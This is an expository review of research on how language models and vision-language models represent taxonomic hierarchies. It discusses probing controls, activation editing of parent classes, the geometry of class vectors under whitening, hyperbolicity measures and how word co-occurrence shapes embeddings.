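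They also tested the smaller model on photographs of insects, including rare species and some that may be new to science. On the possibly new species, a score combining precision and recall rose from 17% to 33% for the insect's order, but only from 11% to 13% for its family. The exact size of these gains is uncertain because the paper reports identical starting scores for familiar and new species, which is an unlikely coincidence.

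The largest improvement came from changing how the model reaches its answers. Li, Zheng and Ling first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list a plant's full classification from its picture. When the species in the list was right, the whole list was right 79% of the time. With the species name in the prompt, the figure was 99.5%. This is consistent with the model being able to recall the broader classes once it has the species, but making mistakes when it infers them from the picture.

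Their system, VL-Taxon, therefore works in two stages. The model first names the species, reasoning from the broadest class downwards, and then uses that name to answer the question. After supervised training and reinforcement learning on plants, its HCA on plants was 63%, almost twice that of the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Leaf accuracy also rose, from 41% to 74%, so some of the gain came from recognising more plants. To measure consistency separately, the researchers looked only at pictures whose species the model got right. It also got all the broader classes right for 44% of these before the training and 85% afterwards.

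The improvement carried over to animals, although the training used only plants. Among animals whose species the model got right, the share with a fully correct path rose from 48% to 72%. The model could hardly have learned animal families from pictures of plants, so it must have learned to use its existing knowledge better. However, an earlier version was trained on examples to list the whole hierarchy before each answer. It learned to begin every list with "Plantae", the plant kingdom, and scored 58% on plants but 4% on animals.

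VL-Taxon's consistency depends partly on the first stage. When the researchers removed that stage and had the trained model answer each question directly, its HCA on plants fell from 63% to 50%. So a model can give consistent answers by using its own earlier answer, without any change in how its activations for owls and birds relate.

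## Reading parent classes from activations, and editing them

Researchers study how a model's activations for a class relate to those for its parent class by probing and editing them, because the model's answers don't show this relationship. Both methods can give high scores for uninteresting reasons, so the results mean little without the right controls.

### When a probe memorises

A probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label the same in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

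Their main task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, because the network does nearly as well on random labels that depend only on which word it is given.

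*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels make the control task unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control therefore differs from the real task in more than whether its labels are meaningful.

For parent classes, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe on new words, as Ravichander and colleagues did. This test may still be too easy if the training set contains closely related words. A probe that has seen Osaka and Kyoto labelled "Japan" could label Tokyo correctly just because it resembles them. Holding out a whole branch of the tree, such as all of Asia, prevents this.

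### When a probe learns about one word only

Even when every test word is new, a classifier may also judge one word alone instead of how two words are related. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, studied classifiers that take vectors for two words, x and y, and decide whether y follows from x, as "animal" follows from "cat". They used older word vectors, built from each word's contexts on Wikipedia. On four of five datasets, a classifier that saw only y scored within five points of the best classifier that saw both words. It had mostly learned to recognize words that name categories, which they call prototypical hypernyms ("hypernym" is the linguists' term for a parent class).

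They confirmed this by recombining correct pairs into wrong ones, such as "banana, animal". The classifiers accepted wrong pairs about 0.935 times as often as correct ones, so a classifier that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would accept about 75% of the wrong ones.

The reason is mathematical. A linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side computes

score(x, y) = p · x + q · y + b,

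so y adds the same amount to the score whatever x is. It follows that

score(banana, fruit) + score(cat, animal) = score(banana, animal) + score(cat, fruit).

If the classifier accepts both correct pairs, the left side is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the wrong pairs. Using the difference y − x doesn't help, because that score also splits into one part for each word. Levy and colleagues added a term for the similarity of x and y, which lowered the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618 but improved overall performance only slightly.

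High selectivity doesn't rule this problem out. A probe that only recognises category words would do well on new pairs and no better than chance on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it had not learned which category goes with which word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property.

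A probe that sees only one word is a better control. Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained a small neural network to decide which word in a WordNet pair is the parent. They scored it by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The probe scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when it saw both words and about 0.85 when it saw only one. They interpret the gap as a sign that the probe infers a relationship between the words, but the probe could also do better simply because it has clues about two individual words instead of one.

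Some recent probes test the direction of the relation. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put word pairs into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They then swapped the words, which reversed the correct label. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on one set of pairs and from 89% to 65% on the other, while unrelated pairs stayed at 91%. The probe therefore captures direction only partly. Even perfect accuracy would not resolve Levy and colleagues' objection, because "animal" is still the category word after the swap.

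Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, use a probe that computes xᵀWy from two words' vectors, x and y. Because it multiplies the vectors together, its output can depend on how they match. They train and test on different words, and subtract the score of a probe trained on random vectors. To test transitivity, they train only on direct pairs, such as robin and bird, and test on indirect ones, such as robin and animal. They find fairly distinct regions for one-way relations such as is-a and part-of, but the vectors reflect the logical properties of these relations only moderately well.

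### From Tokyo to Japan and back

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, derive their probe from the model's own computation instead of fitting it to labels. They call the method Linear Hierarchical Encoding. One of their hierarchies contains the chain

Tokyo → Japan → Eastern Asia → Asia,

and each level of the hierarchy has its own map from child to parent. The map from cities to countries in Llama 3.1 8B works as follows.

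**The map from child to parent.** Let s be the activation at layer 12 for the last token of "Tokyo", in a prompt that asks for its parent. The following layers turn s into an activation at layer 21 that represents the parent. Call this computation F. It is not linear, but for small changes to s it is nearly so, and its slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂F/∂s. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one number in s on one number in the output. The researchers average the Jacobian over eight examples of places and their countries to get a matrix W, and average what remains, F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s, to get an offset b. The map is then

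R(s) = Ws + b,

and R(s) should be close to o, the model's activation for "Japan".

To find out what the activations of Japanese cities have in common, they invert the map. Its matrix, W, is 4,096 × 4,096, and many input directions barely affect its output. Inverting those directions would mostly amplify noise, so they keep only the 160 strongest components, which gives a low-rank pseudo-inverse, W†.

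To build a concept vector v(Japan), they compute W†(o − b) for each example whose parent is Japan, average the results, and scale the average to length 1. This vector is a prototype for the activations of places in Japan. To decode Tokyo's parent, they take the dot product of Tokyo's activation with each candidate country's vector and choose the country with the largest product.

**The edit.** To move Tokyo from Japan to France, they change its activation h at every layer:

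h ← h + β‖h‖ (v(France) − v(Japan)).

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β is 0.085 for this model. If the two concept vectors are at right angles, each edit adds a vector about 12% as long as the activation. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "France" a higher probability than "Japan".

The next level up, where Japan is the child and Eastern Asia is the parent, uses a new map and new concept vectors. A third map goes from Eastern Asia to Asia.

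### How well the maps work

Sakata and colleagues tested two Llama models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They estimated the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The map used to decode Tokyo was therefore estimated without any Asian cities, although building the concept vector for Japan still requires correctly labelled examples.

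The method's baselines were an ordinary linear classifier and a simple average of the activations of each parent's children. The table gives averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Correct parent decoded | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 40% | 16% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |

The method fails to decode about a quarter of the facts, even though the researchers had kept only those that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. Some of the missed facts may be stored in a form that a linear map cannot capture, and Sakata and colleagues warn that their results don't imply that the whole mechanism is linear. A small neural network that they trained for the same task did worse, at 34%.

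In one control, they gave every test item a wrong parent from the same level, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.7%. The method therefore doesn't succeed merely by choosing common parents, since a fixed guess would score about the same with either set of labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they did not retrain the probe on the random labels. Memorisation is not much of a concern here, because each map uses only eight examples and the test items come from separate branches.

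In another control, the researchers replaced the difference between the two concept vectors with a random vector of the same length. These random edits succeeded 0.14% of the time, against 56% for the real ones, so the size of the edit does not explain the effect. The real edits also had side effects. When the researchers applied each one to an item with an unrelated parent, such as applying the Japan-to-France edit to Lagos, the model stopped giving the correct answer 21% of the time.

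The 56% figure also depends on a lenient definition of success, since "France" only has to rank above "Japan". In a related test with the full list of options, the new parent came first in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. The success rate averaged over the domains rose to about 80% when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with plain sentences. But the success rate for the simple average of the children rose more, from 16% to about 55%, so much of the method's advantage is specific to the multiple-choice format.

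### Parts of places and kinds of things

The plain sentences use "is part of" for locations, as in "Tokyo is part of Japan", and "is a" for the other four domains. The study thus mixes geographic containment with the subclass relation. Tokyo is not a kind of Japan, so we can't conclude anything about subclasses from a model's ability to locate it.

The other domains also contain a mix of relations. Hank Aaron is a member of the class "baseball player", not a subclass of it, although "baseball player" is a subclass of "athlete". Research topics belong to broader fields but aren't kinds of them. Organisms are the cleanest test of the subclass relation, with chains such as panther, Carnivora, mammal. For organisms, the method decoded 72% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B, and 57% of edits succeeded. Both figures are close to the averages for all five domains, so the main result in this model doesn't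 depend on the locations.

Every item in the data has exactly one parent class, which Sakata and colleagues list as a limitation. A violin, for example, is both a musical instrument and a wooden object, and nobody has shown how this method would perform on items with two parents.

### One direction per domain

If a model had a general representation of "parent of", a single map should work for cities, animals and companies. Sakata and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. A single map decoded 66% of parents, compared with 75% for the full set of twelve maps, but edits succeeded only 36% of the time, compared with 56%. With one map per domain, shared across levels, edits succeeded 51% of the time. The directions that change the model's answers therefore depend much more on the domain than on the level.

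Transferring a map from one domain to another gave a similar result. Decoding often remained fairly accurate, but edits became much less effective, and almost none succeeded for some pairs of domains. A probe that works across domains is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same representation in all of them.

The domains may still have similar internal structures. The researchers used persistent homology to compare sets of concept vectors that have no items in common. This method grows a ball around every point and records when groups of points join and when loops appear and vanish. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for pairs of domains, and 4.87 between a domain and a baseline of random vectors or nouns from ordinary text.

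This comparison is less convincing than the edits. The concept vectors are averages that have passed through a low-rank inverse and all have length 1, whereas the nouns' activations came straight from the model. Some of the similarity between domains may come from this shared processing. Concept vectors for a relation that forms no hierarchy, such as which instrument a musician plays, would make a better baseline.

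### Information that is present but may not be used

In Qwen3 14B, the method decoded 74% of parents, almost exactly the same share as in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 35% of edits succeeded. For organisms, it decoded 76% of parents, but only 12% of edits succeeded. Sakata and colleagues conclude that information can be available in the activations without driving the model's predictions.

That is one possible reading, but Qwen3 14B might also use the information in a way that this edit doesn't reach, for instance through a nonlinear mechanism. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the parent class, although a successful one is good evidence that a direction affects the answer. The gap between decoding and editing also varies by domain, since 53% of edits to locations worked in the same model. Further training can widen the gap. In instruction-tuned Llama models, decoding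 fell by 4 or 5 points and the success of edits by 7 to 10.

The conclusions one can draw from an edit also depend on where one measures its effect. Diera and Scherp changed a small set of learned features in Llama 3.1 8B's activations for unrelated word pairs, which raised the share that their probe assigned to the parent relation by 69 percentage points. They had chosen the features the probe weighted most heavily, so the probe was almost certain to respond. They did not measure the model's output, so they make no claim about it.

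The most extensive comparison of probes with behaviour concerns grammar, not taxonomies. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the activations of 32 language models. They checked whether models with better probe scores more often preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and found no significant relationship over the whole benchmark. Probe scores did predict performance on one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to. But a control probe that had learned nothing about grammar predicted performance on another, so the one success may be a coincidence.

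The study also looked at individual sentences. To choose between "is" and "are", a model presumably needs to link the verb to its subject. On three of four difficult sets of sentences, for most models, the probe's success in finding the crucial link matched the model's success on the sentence only 40% to 60% of the time, and a coin toss would match half the time. A good probe score is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why taxonomies should be different. The study made no edits, however, so it doesn't show that the models ignore grammatical structure.

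### How far an edit carries up the tree

If a model stored Tokyo's place in the hierarchy as a chain, changing its country to France should also change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe. Changing its country to China should leave the region as Eastern Asia and the continent as Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking separately about the country, region and continent. Where the answer should change, they counted the edit as a success if the new label scored higher than the old one. Where it should stay the same, the correct label had to remain the model's top answer.

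The table gives the success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a country in the same region (Japan to China) | 42% (change) | 85% (preserve) | 85% (preserve) |
| To another region of the same continent (Iraq to Singapore) | 32% (change) | 55% (change) | 85% (preserve) |
| To another continent (Japan to France) | 30% (change) | 56% (change) | 63% (change) |

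The high preservation rates are not very informative on their own, because an edit that does nothing preserves every answer. Editing with the simple average of the children preserved slightly more answers than the main method but changed far fewer. Across the five domains, when an edit failed to change an answer as it should have, the model's top choice stayed the same in 86% of cases.

In the last row, the edit targeted the country, but the continent changed about twice as often. In at least a third of the cases, the model must have ranked Europe above Asia while still ranking Japan above France, so the change of continent cannot have come from a change of country. Qwen3 14B gave a more extreme result on organisms, where an edit meant to change both levels changed the direct parent 2% of the time and the class above it 80% of the time.

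A likely explanation is that the edit makes Tokyo resemble a French city. The concept vector for France is a prototype of places in France, which have much in common with the rest of Europe. The model could then answer "Europe" from the resemblance, without first inferring that Tokyo is in France. The effect of editing different layers fits this explanation. Edits confined to the first ten layers still worked 40% of the time, but those confined to layers 12 to 21 worked only 4% of the time, so the edit has to happen while the model is still working out what "Tokyo" refers to.

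Sakata and colleagues describe effects on average success rates that are partly consistent with the hierarchy. They don't claim that an edit rewrites the whole chain for any one item, or that the change moves up the chain step by step. A test of whether the model relies on the chain would have to change the region the model assigns to Japan, which an edit to Tokyo's activations cannot do, and check whether Tokyo's region changes too.

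## Whether subclass relations have a geometric signature

Sakata and colleagues estimated a vector for each concept from labelled examples, but their method doesn't predict the angle between two concepts' vectors, such as those for Japan and Asia. Other researchers have tried to predict such angles from the meaning of the subclass relation. If they are right, the relation leaves a pattern in a model's vectors that researchers can look for without asking the model any questions.

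### Concepts as directions

The prediction builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its vector space. Park, Choe and Veitch made this precise for concepts with two contrasting values, such as male and female, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). Adding the concept's vector to an activation should make one value more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it, such as whether the text is in English or French.

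Classes such as "animal" have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to them by adding the requirement that the vector for a class make its words more likely without changing their likelihood relative to one another. If the "animal" vector also made "owl" more likely relative to "trout", it would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

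The angles follow from this requirement. Since the probability of a word with unembedding u is proportional to exp(u · h), adding a vector v to the final activation h multiplies the odds of "owl" against "trout" by

exp(v · (u(owl) − u(trout))).

If v is the animal vector, these odds must not change, so v · u(owl) = v · u(trout). The same holds for any two animals, so all animal words have the same dot product with v. All non-animal words also share a single dot product with v, which one can set to zero by choosing the origin.

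Now consider the difference between the bird vector and the animal vector. It distinguishes birds from other animals, and the animal vector must not affect that distinction. Writing v(bird) for the bird vector, and so on, Park and colleagues show that

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0.

The child's vector is therefore the parent's vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. Successive refinements, such as those from animal to bird and from bird to owl, are also perpendicular to each other.

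The vectors for sibling classes are also predicted to form a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four, if the classes are mutually exclusive and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for bird, fish and mammal lay on one line, moving along that line could not raise the probability of one class without changing the odds between the other two.

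### A numerical example

Suppose the vectors have only three coordinates:

- v(animal) = (3, 0, 0)
- v(bird) = (3, 2, 0)
- v(fish) = (3, 0, 2)

| Dot product | Value |
|---|---|
| animal · (bird − animal) | 0 |
| animal · (fish − animal) | 0 |
| animal · (fish − bird) | 0 |
| animal · bird | 9 |
| bird · fish | 9 |
| bird · (animal − bird) | −4 |

The bird and animal vectors are about 34 degrees apart, and only the refinement (0, 2, 0) is at right angles to "animal". Swapping parent and child changes the test result from 0 to −4, whereas an ordinary distance would stay the same.

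Adding v(fish) − v(bird) = (0, −2, 2) moves an activation from bird to fish and leaves the first coordinate, which represents "animal", unchanged. The odds of "owl" against "robin" should also stay the same, as should the odds of "oak" against "rose". The total probability of all animal words can still change, because the theory fixes only the odds between particular words. Adding v(animal) should leave the odds of birds against fish unchanged.

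### Why the result depends on whitening

These right angles depend on a choice of coordinates. A model multiplies unembeddings by activations but never by each other, so its behaviour doesn't fix the angle between two unembeddings. One can replace every unembedding u with A(u − c), for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector c, and every activation h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh. The probabilities stay the same, but the angles can change.

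For example, if A adds half of each unembedding's second coordinate to its first, the bird vector estimated from the new unembeddings becomes (4, 2, 0), while the animal vector stays at (3, 0, 0). The product animal · (bird − animal) is now 3 instead of 0, although the model still predicts the same words.

Park and colleagues choose

A = Cov(u)^(−1/2),

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, and take c to be their average. This operation, called whitening, gives the vocabulary the same spread in every direction. They use it to approximate an inner product under which concepts that vary independently are at right angles. When they only subtracted the average, without whitening, the predicted right angles between parents and refinements did not appear.

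The evidence for whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from an unembedding matrix had no coherent meaning unless the matrix was whitened first. But Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared word vectors with people's ratings of words on scales such as kind to cruel, and found that whitening weakened the correlations by about 20%. They argue that some concepts overlap because their meanings do, and that whitening removes part of this information.

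### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the prediction mainly on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. They took classes from WordNet and counted a word as a member of a class if it belonged to that class or any of the class's descendants. They kept only classes with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes. If a class had several parents, they used only one.

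They estimated each class vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis. If m is the average of the class's whitened word vectors and C is their covariance matrix, the direction d and the class vector v are

d = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖,  v = (d · m) d,

with a pseudo-inverse in place of C⁻¹. Dividing by the covariance favours directions in which the members of the class hardly differ, as the theory requires.

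The researchers first checked whether the vectors worked on new words. They fitted each vector to 70% of the class's words and tested it on the rest, using a scale on which members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the unembeddings contain information about class membership.

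The next check was weaker. Adding the vector from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06. But the reptile-mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, a factor of about three in the odds, so individual pairs often moved substantially. The small average is also partly a result of the fitting method, which looks for a direction on which all animal words score alike and used the tested mammals and reptiles to find it. The changes follow from dot products alone, so they don't test how the model handles any particular text.

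The cosine between a parent's vector and the child's refinement was close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies. The results for nouns in Llama-3-8B were similar.

### The objection from high dimensions

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. In n dimensions, the cosine between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (a post on the forum LessWrong, also presented at the 2025 ICLR conference) that this near-orthogonality, together with whitening, explains the results.

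They reran Park and colleagues' code on three kinds of control:

- categories of emotion, where joy and sadness looked perpendicular although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions;
- five nonsense categories, each with roughly a hundred unrelated objects, which gave similar right angles and simplices;
- a random, untrained unembedding matrix, in which the animal classes still showed the same geometry.

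They also give a toy example. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and whitening makes their vectors exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Invent a class "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a subclass "lant" containing only a. If the vector for each class is the average of its members,

blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 1/3,

so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0. The right angle appears although the classes mean nothing. (The post uses the sum of the members instead of the average, for which this particular product is −2.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its word vectors perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues argue that most will be nearly so.

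Park replied to an earlier version of the post, pointing out that the emotion plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, with no estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness − joy" was 0.68, so neither pair was perpendicular. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added several.

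One new baseline replaced each class's parent with a random class, which moved the cosine far from 0. If a child c and an unrelated vector p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71 because the difference contains −p. The baseline therefore shows only that a child's vector overlaps with its real parent's, and some overlap is inevitable because the two classes share words.

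The same problem appeared with the shuffled vectors. Parents and refinements stayed perpendicular, as in the toy example, because the child's words were still a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues then estimated each class from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of around −0.2. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning and not just nested word lists.

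The objection seems decisive for the simplices, since almost any few vectors in 2,048 dimensions form one. For the right angles, the split-sample result rules out the simplest version of the objection. It doesn't establish that the subclass relation is responsible, because the words in a real class also resemble each other more than those in a shuffled class. A random 70% of a real class therefore gives nearly the same class vector as the full list.

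The vectors of sibling classes provide clearer evidence of semantic structure. In Gemma, the vectors for mammal and bird had a substantial positive cosine, as the theory predicts if both contain "animal", but siblings became nearly perpendicular after shuffling. High dimensionality can't explain that difference. However, any method that gives similar words similar vectors could produce it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that embeddings constructed from co-occurrence alone also pass the right-angle test.

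### What a discriminating test would need

A better control would keep the nesting and the similarity of the words but remove the subclass relation. For example, one could compare birds within animals to birds within an invented class of birds and tools. Another control could use a theme as the parent, such as everything to do with cooking as the parent of kitchen utensils. If these parents gave angles as close to 90 degrees as real parent classes do, right angles would not be a signature of the subclass relation.

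The parent's and child's vectors should also come from entirely separate words. The split-sample test reduced the overlap, but about 70% of the words used for a child were still in the parent's sample.

Averages over many classes can mislead too. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's, weighted by their size, then the refinements must sum to zero under the same weighting, and so must their dot products with the parent. Some refinements can therefore have positive cosines with the parent and others negative ones, even when the average suggests that they are orthogonal to it. The test should report how far individual cosines are from 0 and compare this with the spread among matched controls.

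Vector length needs a similar control. In the numerical example, the child's vector is longer than the parent's, so length could indicate which class contains the other. But child classes have fewer words than their parents, and averages of a few random vectors are also longer than averages of many. The control classes should therefore match the real ones in size.

The test should also include the model's behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, provide a useful design, although they studied scales such as beautiful to ugly rather than taxonomies. They edited the activations for a word in Llama models and measured how the model rated the word on other scales. Moving a word towards "beautiful" also tended to move it towards "soft", and these side effects were larger for scales whose directions had a higher cosine with the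 edited scale's direction. The same experiment could check whether an edit from plant to animal leaves the model's choice between bird and fish unchanged, and whether larger deviations from a right angle produce larger side effects.

As Sakata and colleagues point out, Park and colleagues' method covers only the unembedding layer and concepts with single-token names, so it can't handle a name like "Babe Ruth" or show what happens in earlier layers.

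### Trees and curved space

Another approach uses distances instead of angles. If every class in a taxonomy has three children, there are 3 classes one level down, 9 two levels down and 59,049 ten levels down. The number of classes grows exponentially with depth, but the space in a flat plane doesn't. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, so points that represent distant branches must crowd together.

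Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, so a circle's circumference grows much faster with its radius than in Euclidean space. In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh(r), or roughly πeʳ. At radius 10, that is about 69,000, enough to give each of the 59,049 classes more than one unit of length along the circle. A taxonomy can therefore fit into very few hyperbolic dimensions, with broad classes near the centre and specific ones near the edge.

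In 2017, Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela reported that hyperbolic embeddings of WordNet's nouns were far better than Euclidean ones, even in 200 dimensions. Bansal and Benton repeated the experiment in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (2021). The table shows how well the distances recovered each noun's ancestors, measured by mean average precision. A score of 100% means that every ancestor was closer to the noun than every non-ancestor.

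| Dimensions | Flat | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 85.6% |
| 20 | 11.2% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 200 | 92.2% | 89.3% |

The original study reported only 16.8% for flat embeddings in 200 dimensions. Bansal and Benton suspect that the study confined these embeddings to a ball of radius 1, a limit that hyperbolic embeddings of this type need but flat ones don't. When they imposed that limit themselves, they got a similarly low 12.5%. Hyperbolic space is therefore a large advantage in 5 or 20 dimensions, but language models have thousands, so the shape of a taxonomy is no strong reason to expect them to develop a curved geometry.

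### Measuring how tree-like a set of vectors is

Researchers can still test whether the distances between a model's vectors resemble distances in a tree. The usual measure is Gromov's δ. To compute it, they split four points into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and add the two distances for each split. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, and it is 0 for any four points in a tree.

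Suppose a tree has owl and robin under bird, trout and salmon under fish, and bird and fish directly under animal. Counting each link as one step, owl and robin are two steps apart, as are trout and salmon, while either bird is four steps from either fish. The four animals can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives sums of 4, 8 and 8. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, so here it is 0. For the corners of a unit square, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is about 0.41. Dividing by the largest distance, the diagonal, gives 0.29, the highest value possible for four points in flat space of any dimension. Some papers, including *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024), double this figure, so reported values are not always comparable.

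Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured hyperbolicity in each layer of ten open language models, using the distances between the tokens of each prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B they report values of about 0.995 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.68 in the last layer, and they conclude that final layers are usually more tree-like. However, they describe using Euclidean distances and the undoubled formula, which cannot give a value above 0.29. Their calculation must differ from their description, so the pattern across layers is hard to interpret. Any tree among the tokens of a prompt might also reflect grammar instead of a taxonomy.

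*The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) found significantly negative curvature in the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports an average of about 0.3 for text embeddings and values closer to 0 for the image embeddings of some models that divide pictures into labelled regions. These results are compatible with a taxonomy, but they don't show which tree the embeddings fit.

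High dimensionality is also a problem here, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all about the same distance apart. The three sums are then almost equal, and δ is close to 0. These distances resemble those in a tree where every point has its own branch from a single centre, with no intermediate classes. A low δ is therefore evidence of a taxonomy only if it is clearly lower than the value for shuffled or random vectors and the distances also match the taxonomy in question.

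### Training a hierarchy into the vectors

Researchers can also train vectors to form a hierarchy. In *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024), Yuan He and colleagues retrained language-model encoders on known parent-child pairs so that their outputs would form a hierarchy in hyperbolic space. Success with this method shows that an encoder can learn such an arrangement, but doesn't show that it had one before retraining.

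Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, go further and don't start from a language model at all. They place each WordNet noun at a point in a spacetime with two dimensions of space and one of time, borrowed from special relativity. A child must lie in its parent's future light cone, the region that a signal from the parent could reach without exceeding the speed of light. With the speed of light set to 1, this means

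t(child) − t(parent) > distance(child, parent).

Light cones suit the subclass relation better than distances do because they define an order that is also asymmetric and transitive. If owl lies in the future light cone of bird, bird can't lie in that of owl, and if bird lies in the future light cone of animal, so does owl.

The algorithm gives each noun a random position in space and sets all the times to 0. Then, for each known pair, it moves the child later in time if the pair violates the condition. A noun's inferred parent is the point in its past with the smallest spacetime interval from it. This initially recovers about 90% of the hierarchies, and the algorithm then moves the misplaced nouns until every one matches WordNet.

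The researchers perfectly embedded 82,115 nouns after keeping only one line of ancestors for each. They also perfectly embedded the mammals with their ambiguities, including ten classes with two routes to the top. But the algorithm checks its output against WordNet and corrects every error, so a perfect score shows that three dimensions can store the hierarchy. The positions start random and the algorithm uses no text, so it couldn't place a new noun without being given its parent.

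## How word co-occurrence produces tree-shaped embeddings

Unlike Anabalón and colleagues' algorithm, a language model has no WordNet to correct it, yet its word vectors have some of the geometry that Park and colleagues predicted. Nava and Wyart's explanation is that words for related things tend to appear near each other in text, and vectors fitted to how often words appear together will form a tree, even if nothing in the training refers to subclasses.

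### From counts to vectors

They start by assuming that the closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they co-occur, after adjusting for how common each word is. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". Distance is the number of links between two words, whether the path goes up the hierarchy, down it or both. The assumption is about averages, so individual pairs can depart from it.

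Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the share for word i with any partner. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from this:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is −2 if two words never appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It cannot exceed 2.

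An eigenvector of M* is a list v with one number per word, such that multiplying v by the matrix only rescales it: M*v = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed that a close approximation of word2vec learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If vₖ is the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and λₖ its eigenvalue, then coordinate k of word i's embedding is

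√λₖ · vₖ(i).

The approximation costs little. On a standard set of word analogies it scored 65%, against 68% for word2vec itself.

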